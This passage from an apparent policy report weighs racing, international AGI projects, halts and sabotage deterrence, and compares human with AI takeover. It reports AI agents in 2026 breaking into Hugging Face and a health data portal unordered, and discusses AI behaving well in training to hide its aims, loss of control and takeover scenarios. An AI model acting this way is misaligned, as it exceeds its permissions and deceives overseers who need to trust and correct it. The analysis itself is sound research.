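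The case for a lead also contains a conflict, because a country that slows down for safety uses up its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, but proposed doing so without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this view, democracies can slow down only until China is about to catch up, unless China slows down too.

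### Whether a decisive strategic advantage is attainable

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), divides the case for racing into four claims:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the one that gets it.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost.
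- Trying is still its best option after rivals have reacted.

He thinks advocates usually argue about the last claim and assume the others. He mainly doubts the third. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. Even the few dozen or few hundred people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age technology, have driven off every attempt at contact. China is much closer to the United States in strength than any of them.

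These examples are weaker than they look, because the United States never used its full strength in those wars and nobody has much reason to conquer North Sentinel. Mateusz is asking whether a country could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm, which is a demanding test. A ruthless rival that cared less about the harm would need a smaller advantage. Destroying missiles and data centres also requires a smaller advantage than governing a hostile population. In the Gulf War, for example, the coalition wrecked Iraq's army in days, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

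People also disagree about whether a small lead would grow. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, whoever is slightly ahead will pull further ahead every month. AI now does a good deal of that research, so this is less speculative than it was in 2024. But faster progress doesn't prevent others from copying the leader. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April 2026, argues that AI improves continuously and has no single threshold that brings a decisive advantage. Anthropic also says the competition has no finish line, although it expects a lead in computing power to compound.

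Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine also requires the winner to keep control of its AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should expect to control a technology powerful enough to make armies, factories and alliances irrelevant. This seems to me the most serious problem with the argument.

A lead of a few months is most likely to bring dominance if AI improves explosively, which is also when developers would find it hardest to control. A higher initial risk of losing control justifies a larger sacrifice to reduce it, so someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast of explosive progress has more reason for caution than someone who expects slow progress.

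If nobody can get a decisive advantage, losing the race matters less, because a Chinese lead would not determine everyone else's future. The United States also couldn't enforce safety rules on the world. Lock-in inside China would remain possible whichever country led, since a government doesn't need the world's best AI to automate its police. Aschenbrenner's deal wouldn't prevent this, because it includes a promise not to interfere.

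*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. Aschenbrenner accepted that a Chinese government with such an advantage might leave other countries alone, but thought the history of dictators made it unwise to count on this.

### What the winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks what the United States would do if it reached superintelligence a year or two before China. In this scenario, China's leaders realise their mistake, declare an emergency and start a crash programme, which is easier now that they know superintelligence is possible. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects, bomb them, share the technology to buy China off, or enjoy rapid economic growth until China catches up. If it is unwilling to do anything that would stop a rival, Gwern sees little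 point in having won.

Gwern compares this to the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Hitler and continued after its leaders could see that Germany had no serious rival project. The American bomb then gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on Moscow. This might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but it was never going to happen. Gwern also rejects the answer that the AI will think of something, because its plan might well be one the government has already refused to carry out.

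Advocates have an answer, though it is thin. Besides Aschenbrenner's deal, they can point to the "entente strategy" that Amodei proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under Amodei's strategy, a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. The coalition would grow until its adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

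Mateusz replies that this works only if China can't catch up in the meantime. He doubts that the United States would use force to stop China, since it didn't attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Sabotage by hacking would be hard too. Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years to prepare, and China has more and better-trained technical staff than Iran.

Past restraint doesn't rule out a bargain, since a bargain doesn't require carrying out a threat. But China would have to believe that it had lost and that the United States would keep its promises once nobody could enforce them. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei explains how to make such promises credible. If the bargain fails and force is unacceptable, democracies would have to stay ahead indefinitely, and the time they were supposed to spend on safety would keep shrinking.

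### Attack and provocation

The more decisive a lead would be, the more reason the side behind has to attack before the leader can use it. Aschenbrenner expected a "big incentive" to disable enemy data centres before one side pulled irreversibly ahead. He hoped that offering China a deal would discourage a last-ditch attack, but he wanted to make the offer only once it was clear that the United States would win, and by then China would have little to lose by striking. Mateusz adds that even the side more likely to win might strike first to remove its remaining chance of losing. Such a war could leave everyone worse off than a victory by either country, so the risk of one makes racing less valuable.

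Another objection is that racing creates the rival it is meant to beat. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build human-level AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that its report cited no evidence that China was trying to build such AI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz judged in early 2025 that China was mostly interested in particular uses of AI. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly described a Chinese plan to follow a year or two behind and win by putting AI into factories, drones and weapons.

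By September 2026 this was harder to maintain. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that a senior Chinese official had called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and that Beijing had no intention of slowing down while it was behind. The objection predicts that China would respond to American racing this way, so the report doesn't refute it. Nor does the report mean that China would now stop if the United States did. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state newspaper China Daily dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as an attempt to blunt China's advance, though it also supported talks on AI safety. China is unlikely to join in restraint that openly aims to preserve an American lead.

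### Leads of different lengths

One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought that the choice between American and Chinese superintelligence almost never comes up, though people often argue as if it did. In this participant's view, a more realistic choice is between the United States getting there 6 to 12 months ahead of China and getting there 3 to 6 months ahead.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) puts the American lead over China at six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half. If China kept going at full speed, Aschenbrenner's six-month safety delay would use up nearly all of that lead. But Chinese laboratories advance partly by copying American ones, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies held back new models for an extra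 six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

Under the break-even rule, a strategy that loses the race has to cut the takeover risk far more than one that loses only part of a lead. This comparison keeps the values of 0.8 for an American-led future and 0.625 for a Chinese-led one, with a takeover worth 0.1 and a starting takeover risk of 30%. A strategy that turned a certain American win into a certain Chinese one would have to cut the takeover risk by about 23 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a slowdown instead shortened the American lead by three months, and thereby raised the chance of China coming out on top from 20% to 25%, it would have to cut the takeover risk by only about one point.

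The five-point increase is a guess, and someone who thinks a few months could bring a decisive advantage would put it much higher. Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Each month does have some value, but that doesn't establish how much takeover risk a month is worth. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and many wanted tighter export controls so that the country could slow down later. Qian thinks anxiety about China is more of an obstacle than the measured gap, and expects that unless people address that anxiety, the need to get further ahead first will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

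## The case against any one state reaching superintelligence alone

People who debate whether to race or slow down usually assume that one country will reach superintelligence first and decide what happens next. Some researchers want to prevent this. Rival states could build superintelligence together, agree not to build it for now, or threaten to sabotage anyone who tries to build it alone. These plans differ widely in who would end up in charge.

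### Building it together

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by William MacAskill, co-author of *Beyond Existential Risk*, describes a joint project that would build AGI (artificial general intelligence) first and superintelligence later. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He calls the design a work in progress and is sure that many details are wrong, but it is much more concrete than most proposals of this size.

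His model is Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up to own a global communications satellite system. He and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) that Intelsat is a better model for governing AGI than the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because most uses of AGI will probably be commercial.

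The project's nine founders would include the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would ban the training of frontier models anywhere else, hire one or more companies to do the work, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that agree not to train such models themselves, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide most matters alone.

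This falls short of rivals sharing control. Under Forethought's plan, China would be invited to join, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to allow that. Half of the 10% is split equally among countries and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so if nearly every country qualified, it would receive less than 1%. It could buy more, but never enough to outvote the United States. Intelsat had a similar limit, because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

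On the scale used here, a good future in which rival states share control scores 1. MacAskill's project would more likely lead to an American-led future with allies who can say no, so it shouldn't get that score automatically. A United Nations project would come closer to shared control. He thinks it would be more legitimate and more likely to include China. But he also thinks it would be less feasible, vulnerable to Security Council stalemate, and likely to need more concessions to authoritarian countries.

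### Agreeing not to build it

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to control it. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), distinguishes an "Off Switch" from a "Halt". The Off Switch is the technology, law and institutions governments would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and the Halt is the decision to use it. The Halt would last until researchers had good reason to think they could resume without a catastrophe, which might take decades. A government that doubts the danger from misaligned AI could still want the Off Switch, since the same monitoring would help against terrorism.

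The agenda compares this with three other scenarios. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide, much as Aschenbrenner and Amodei have suggested. In Light-Touch, companies continue developing AI with little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries slow AI progress by threatening each other's projects. The team rated how much each scenario risks four kinds of catastrophe. Of these, "loss of control" is close to what this report calls AI takeover, and "misuse" includes terrorists making biological weapons.

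| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A halt is rated at least as well as a national project in every column. If the ratings are right, someone choosing between the two doesn't have to trade the risk of takeover against the risk of dictatorship. But the ratings are one team's judgements, without probabilities, and the team already favours a halt. The ratings also seem to be for a halt that works, since the agenda lists the difficulty of achieving one separately.

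During a halt, today's governments would keep the power they have, and whoever ran the monitoring would gain some. The plan doesn't specify who would build superintelligence afterwards, and the agenda describes a halt as "not a complete strategy". Any estimate of a halt's value is therefore partly a guess about what follows, which might be a joint project or another race. A permanent halt would be a crunch in Bostrom's sense.

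### Holding each other back

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country behind in the race to superintelligence has a reason to wreck a rival's project before it finishes. If the rival rushes and loses control of the superintelligence, every country is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it may gain what they call a "strategic monopoly", which would upend even nuclear deterrence and leave every other country at its mercy. To prevent both outcomes, the country that is behind could secretly degrade a training run or bomb the data centre.

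If every state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to reach superintelligence alone, none should try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The paper argues that MAIM already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers, because such attempts are fairly easy to sabotage.

Under MAIM, no state wins the race to superintelligence. Each state keeps its own AI, but only up to the point at which its rivals would attack. Below that point, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete hard by making their own chips and using AI in their armies and economies. This resembles the balance of power that Carlsmith hoped to preserve, but only between states, so a government could still use AI to keep itself in power permanently at home.

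The threat also applies to a country that is only careless. China and the United States could each want to stop the other's project because it might release a misaligned superintelligence, even if neither cared about the other's values. Alexandr Wang, one of the authors and now Meta's chief AI officer, has since become more worried about that risk. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. If he is right, the AI would probably gain the monopoly that states fear a rival will get.

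### Where the trade-off shrinks

A country racing alone has a reason to skimp on safety, and if it succeeds, nobody can check what its leaders do next. Sharing or blocking control might reduce both dangers. Forethought's project would pool the resources of several countries, which could give it a larger lead over outsiders than the United States would have alone. That lead could let it stop at dangerous moments, and MacAskill thinks being able to pause even for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

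He also expects a coalition of democracies to be harder to turn into a dictatorship than a single democracy. Each member would fear losing its power to the others and so would demand checks. The median leader of several democracies also almost certainly doesn't want absolute power, though any one elected leader might. This is plausible, but the second reason is weaker if one member has most of the votes.

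In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a human takeover, an outcome valued at 0.12, lowered the value of a future without AI takeover from 0.72 to 0.66. A joint project that halved that chance would raise the value to 0.69. Using such a project to lower the risk of AI takeover would therefore not require accepting a worse future if AI takeover is avoided.

The project could even be somewhat worse at safety and still break even. If the takeover risk starts at 40% and a takeover is worth 0.1, the project could raise the risk by about three percentage points before it did worse overall. It may need that margin, because the drawbacks MacAskill lists for involving more countries include bureaucracy, as well as incompetence that leads to an AI takeover.

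A trade-off returns if the international project is easier to capture than a national one, or if it breaks down and the race restarts with less time left. Someone who values an American-led future far above one shared with China must also count China's gains against the project. Those gains are small in MacAskill's version, which is also why China might refuse to join.

### Cheating

The danger of secret cheating, which led Aschenbrenner to reject early treaties, depends on how much equipment a cheat would have to hide. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for any training run above 10^27 operations. An H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, the run would take 100,000 chips nearly ten months. A site with that many chips needs well over 100 megawatts, so it would be hard to hide from satellites and spies.

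The limit will lose its effect unless it is lowered as AI methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same ability to a tenth, 10,000 chips could do the work of 100,000. The draft lets the project change the limit for this reason, but the project would have to know about the better methods, including any that a cheater had discovered and kept secret. Many of the roughly 400 research questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concern problems like this, such as how inspectors could confirm that known chips aren't being used to break a halt, and what governments could restrict besides chips.

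Inspectors also need enough time to catch a cheat. One of the agenda's research questions is how long a country would take to reach a given level of AI from different starting points. If governments halt development before AI can do most AI research, a cheat would need a large staff and probably years of work. If they halt it afterwards, a cheat might need only some chips and a stolen model. So the longer governments wait to agree on a halt, the harder it becomes to police.

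The risk of secret cheating under an agreement has to be compared with the risk of having no agreement, when rivals can openly build as fast as they like. A country cheating in secret would probably move more slowly than an open competitor, but the country that kept its word would have given up its lead and might discover the cheating too late. Forethought's plan would make cheating less attractive by giving outside countries that comply a share of the profits, cheap access to AI and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all of that, along with any trade in AI. This might hold Brazil or India to the bargain, but losing trade would hardly deter a country that expected to win a decisive strategic advantage by cheating.

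### From sabotage to war

Nuclear deterrence aims to prevent a strike that everyone would recognise. A bid for superintelligence is harder to identify, because it consists of training runs that look much like last year's, in buildings that also serve paying customers. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that defining thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects are difficult, open-ended problems. To keep deterrence stable, they suggest that states announce in advance how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities.

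The threat of sabotage works only within a narrow range of security. As the MIRI team points out, projects must be secure enough that terrorists can't steal a model, but open enough that rival states can see progress and sabotage it. Rivals can do both because today's methods need many thousands of advanced chips in one project. If that changes, a state might attack a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one.

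Deterrence also requires each side to believe that the other would use force. Mateusz doubted that the United States would use force against China's AI projects. If Beijing doubts it too, the threat won't deter it, and if Beijing is wrong, two nuclear powers may be at war. The team rated the risk of war as high for this scenario, the same as for a national project.

Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. If a future without AI takeover is worth 0.7 and one with a takeover is worth 0.1, deterrence that cuts the takeover risk by five percentage points gains 0.03. A four-point increase in the risk of a war that wiped out all Earth-originating intelligence would cancel nearly all of this gain. Few wars would be that destructive, and a war that left survivors would lose less value, so deterrence could still be worthwhile if it raised the risk of such a war by more than four points. But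 it would have to reduce takeover risk substantially to justify a noticeably higher chance of nuclear war.

Even the joint project might begin with threats. Forethought lists ways other countries could push the United States into joining. They could refuse to supply chip-making equipment, and some could threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill doubts such threats would need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little by joining.

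### Years of delay

MacAskill's proposed international project would probably lead to AGI sooner, because governments would pay for larger training runs than companies could. He says he would gladly accept that if the developers gained more control over the process, including the ability to stop and start. But someone who wants more time for safety research might well prefer a slower national project.

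On Bostrom's assumptions about life expectancy, more than half of the people now alive would die during a thirty-year halt. Someone who gives moral weight to all future beings would instead worry that some other disaster ends Earth-originating intelligence during the halt, or that the halt becomes permanent. Deterrence has no planned length and would last until it failed or states replaced it with an agreement.

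### A single world authority

Under a joint project, no one else may train the most advanced AI. A dictator who captured the project might therefore have no rivals to deal with, unlike one who captured a single country. MacAskill names concentration of power as one of his main hesitations about the project, particularly compared with well-regulated private companies. A halt creates a weaker version of the same danger, since someone has to be able to inspect and close data centres in every country.

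If capture of the joint project in the earlier example led to a future worth −0.5 instead of 0.12, the value of the project's future without AI takeover would fall from 0.69 to about 0.66. That is no better than the national strategy with its 10% risk. But a future worth −0.5 is far worse than extinction. For milder kinds of bad rule, the chance of capture matters more than the captured body's rule over the whole world.

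Under Forethought's main safeguard, major decisions would need both two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include what goals the AI may have, when to deploy it, whether to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any change to the treaty. With nine founders, four of the smaller ones could together block the United States.

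The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the rule about founders and counts only votes. This is a serious gap because companies can buy shares but don't get votes. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so it could rewrite the treaty by itself. Capping any one country's votes or restoring the founders' rule would fix this.

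MacAskill would also divide physical control. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. This protects a stored copy well, but a model needs its weights in usable form while it runs, and half of the machines would be in the United States. The switches therefore have to work even if the host government sends soldiers into the data centre.

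He would also forbid the AI to be loyal to any one country or person. This ban may be the most important safeguard once AI can guard buildings and run armies, because a rebellious government would then need the AI's help. The ban only works if the members can check the AI's loyalties, which is part of the unsolved problem of alignment.

The last safeguard is a time limit. The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The limit is meant to avoid locking in rules that nobody yet understands, but it may come too late. At the pace Aschenbrenner expects, five years would bring half a century's worth of military progress. By then the strongest member would have little reason to give anything up, and the draft has no provision for a missed deadline.

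### US-China talks in 2026

So far, American and Chinese diplomacy has produced much less than any of these designs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks in the United States. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said the next round would take place in November.

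The American text calls the U.S.-China dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both, explains that Trump dislikes the word AI and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The American name therefore isn't evidence that the governments are negotiating over superintelligence as researchers use the word.

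Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, expected the November talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for firmer rules, with shared definitions of serious risk, deadlines for reporting incidents, and consequences for not reporting them.

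Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Taken literally, that position rules out both a halt and a joint project with power over American companies. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date for the next round of the US-China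 AI dialogue.

Of the three designs, the incident channel would help deterrence most. In 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government health data portal without anyone ordering them to. If an agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for sabotage. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an attack wasn't deliberate. A phone line would at least let them try, though the governments have yet to say what counts as an incident or who would answer.

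Experts don't expect much more soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the same outlet that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits now. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. Governments that wanted an off switch would need the same reports, so they could build this part of it without agreeing on a halt.

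## The case that rule by a few people could be worse than AI takeover

Preventing an AI takeover may leave a human dictator in charge instead. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, questioned whether this would be an improvement, as most people who study these risks assume. He called the piece a rough research note and said he was leaning towards its conclusion. If he is right, making AI obedient and then putting it in a few people's hands could do more harm than good.

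### Training compared with evolution and upbringing

Davidson first compared ordinary people with ordinary AI systems, before considering which of them would seize power. He thought the models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient, more honest and less selfish than a typical person, and attributed this to how each had learned to behave. Evolution rewarded humans for selfishness whenever they could get away with it. Upbringing corrects some of this, but parents and teachers can't read a child's thoughts or watch all day, so children still often benefit from being selfish. Developers can monitor a model throughout its training and reward good conduct far more often than any human is rewarded for it.

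Davidson saw a problem with assuming that later models would behave the same way. They would spend most of their training on automatically scored tasks such as programming, and would pick up drives like making steady progress and using resources well. An AI with those drives might waste large parts of the future, although he still expected it to create a lot of value. His description of current models is also out of date. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 without orders were not behaving better than a typical person, though a break-in is poor evidence of cruelty or greed.

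Critics in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note doubted that good behaviour in training shows good aims. They argued that an AI that understood its situation would behave well during training whatever its aims, so rewarding good behaviour wouldn't favour one set of aims over another. Someone replied that a system which is kind in every relevant situation simply is kind. But controlling the whole world is a very unusual situation, and kindness in chat conversations may not carry over to it.

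Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought Davidson would be right if alignment turns out to be easy and wrong if it is hard. Harder alignment makes a takeover more likely and worsens the aims of an AI that takes over. Hubinger expected the shift towards automatically scored training to make alignment considerably harder.

### Comparing only those who seize power

Most people would never try to rule the world, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either, so the useful comparison is between an AI that did seize power and a person who did. An AI takeover suggests that attempts at alignment failed, and a human takeover suggests that the person is unusually ruthless. The AI and the person are therefore both likely to be worse than average for their kind, and how much worse depends on how much each kind varies.

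Imagine scoring 100 people and 100 AI systems on how well they would use absolute power, where 0 is as bad as extinction. Anyone who scores below 3 is unscrupulous enough to seize power given the chance.

| Group | Scores | Average of all | Average of those below 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80 score 5, 20 score 2 | 4.4 | 2 |
| AI systems | 90 score 8, 10 score 0 | 7.2 | 0 |

The AI systems are better on average than the humans, and only half as many would seize power. But their scores are more spread out, and the ones that would seize power are worse than the humans who would. Davidson thought something like this could be true because people know roughly how much human values vary but much less about what future AI systems will want.

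Small changes can reverse the result. If two of the twenty ruthless people are sadists who score −20, the average for people who seize power drops from 2 to −0.2, below the AI systems' score of 0. Davidson thought the worst humans might well be this much worse than the rest.

He also said that it was wrong to think about who takes over in terms of a single line between good and bad values. Whether someone seizes power depends largely on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI could want good things for everyone and still lack that restraint. A takeover would then be strong evidence that developers had failed to make it accept human control, but only moderate evidence that its other aims were bad. If half of the ten AI systems that seize power have good aims and would score 8, the average for the ten rises to 4, twice that of the people in the table.

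This argument depends on developers being able to teach an AI good aims even when they can't teach it restraint. One critic expected the aims of any AI capable of taking over to be close to random. Someone who believes this would learn little about an AI's aims from seeing it seize power, because they already expected those aims to be bad. The disagreement is then about how hard alignment is, and assuming that a takeover has happened doesn't help settle it.

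According to another comment in the discussion, extra alignment work matters most in worlds where developers would only just fail without it. An AI from one of those worlds is more likely to have kept some human values, so the takeovers that this work prevents may be milder than the average AI takeover.

### What is known about dictators

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann collected evidence about the kind of person who gains absolute power. They looked at four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had them. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. When the men who plotted to kill Hitler in 1944 were slowly hanged, he had the hangings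 filmed, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

Three notorious cases can't show how common such traits are among rulers. Althaus and Baumann warn that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who caused great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. They also name autocrats who governed fairly well, including Juan Carlos I of Spain, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. However, Juan Carlos and Marcus Aurelius were each the previous ruler's chosen heir, so their conduct is weak evidence of how people who take power for themselves would govern.

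Nai and Toros (2020) made a more systematic comparison in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*. They asked election scholars to rate the personalities of 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, with about six scholars rating each. They then compared 14 right-wing leaders with autocratic tendencies, such as Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán and Donald Trump, with the other 143 candidates.

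| Trait, rated from 0 to 4 | 14 "autocrats" | Other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

The gap shrinks but remains when the leaders are compared only with other right-wing politicians, though for Machiavellianism it falls just short of conventional statistical significance. This comparison matters because the raters leaned slightly left and might have judged right-wing leaders harshly. A bigger weakness is that Nai and Toros picked leaders known for threatening opponents and fighting with the press, and the raters had probably noticed the same behaviour. They also did not measure sadism. All 14 leaders came to power through elections, and someone who used AI to seize a country might be quite different, since they would need fewer followers and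 more technical skill.

The evidence supports Davidson's claim that seeking power selects for bad character, but it doesn't show how strong the selection is or how a narcissist would behave with nothing left to fear. Davidson noted that many ruthless people harm others to get ahead, and that a ruler with total security and limitless wealth would have less reason to do so. A commenter pointed out that such a ruler would also lose reasons to be decent. Past conquerors treated some people well because they needed soldiers, officials and allies. A ruler with machines that obey him would need nobody, so his subjects' lives would depend on what he happens to want.

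### Why a human ruler might still be better

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had commented on Davidson's draft, replied that the question had often come up at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where he used to work. He recalled that he and others concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover, though he didn't give the estimates behind that conclusion. He thought Davidson's own arguments pointed the same way, with a lot of uncertainty.

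One reason to prefer human rule to AI takeover is that an AI's aims might be completely alien. Davidson conceded in an earlier version of his summary that such an AI might do nothing of value, and that this was less likely with a human. He still expected AI to care about things people would recognise, because humans and machines learn many of the same concepts from the same world. His critics pointed to systems that had learned the wrong goal in training, such as one that was meant to spot tumours in medical images but learned to spot rulers instead. That example shows that an AI can learn a goal nobody wanted, but it doesn't show that AI concepts are alien, because a ruler is a familiar object.

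Extinction is also more likely under AI takeover than under rule by a few people. Hardly anyone wants all humans dead, and most human desires, including nasty ones like the desire to be feared, require other people to exist. Many possible AI aims would lead to human extinction as a side effect. But a dictator who preferred artificial companions might replace almost everyone, or keep only the ethnic group he favoured. A critic answered that even these outcomes would be far better than extinction, because the survivors might one day live in a better world.

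That hope depends on the ruler changing his mind, making concessions or giving up power. People sometimes do these things, as when Juan Carlos inherited General Franco's powers and helped turn Spain into a democracy. People can also be persuaded or shamed, and they die. Davidson replied that a ruler would ask his superintelligence how to make his position permanent, and that its advice might include how to avoid dying. The ruler also wouldn't need to bargain with allies if AI had replaced them.

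Another argument for preferring a human ruler is that he might not care about most of the universe. Tyrants care intensely about the people around them but seldom about distant galaxies, so a cruel ruler might make life terrible nearby while the rest of the universe went fairly well. But some rulers hold firm views about how everyone should live. One commenter also suggested that a purely selfish immortal would take all the matter he could reach and store its energy to prolong his own life, leaving the rest of the universe empty. That outcome has a value close to 0, about the same as an AI takeover has for people who expect the AI's aims to be alien.

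### Cruelty and revenge

Davidson thought humans were more likely than AI to do evil deliberately, out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange aims might kill people who were in its way, but it would have no particular wish to hurt them. Althaus and Baumann feared that a sadist with advanced technology could create suffering on an unprecedented scale, and that nobody could restrain him if he ruled permanently. Many people who aren't sadists believe that some wrongdoers deserve terrible punishment, and a ruler with that belief could impose it on his enemies with a clear conscience.

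Even a small chance of such a future can decide the comparison. Suppose an AI takeover is worth 0.1 and a human takeover is usually worth 0.3. With some probability q, however, the human ruler is cruel and the future is worth −10. A human takeover is worse in expectation when:

0.3(1 − q) − 10q < 0.1

Rule by a few people is worse than AI takeover if q, the probability that the ruler is cruel, is above about 2%. If a cruel ruler's future is worth −1, the threshold rises to about 15%, and if it is worth −100, the threshold falls to 0.2%. Nobody knows q to within a factor of ten, and the value of the worst futures is even less certain, so people can agree about typical dictators and still reach opposite conclusions.

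The value of an AI takeover could also be below 0. An AI that learned human values imperfectly might keep conscious beings alive in miserable conditions, and Althaus and Baumann worried that AI could pick up malevolent people's willingness to make threats. If an AI takeover has a 1% chance of a future worth −10, the limit for q rises from about 2% to about 3%. The comparison therefore depends on how much more likely cruelty is under a human ruler than under an AI.

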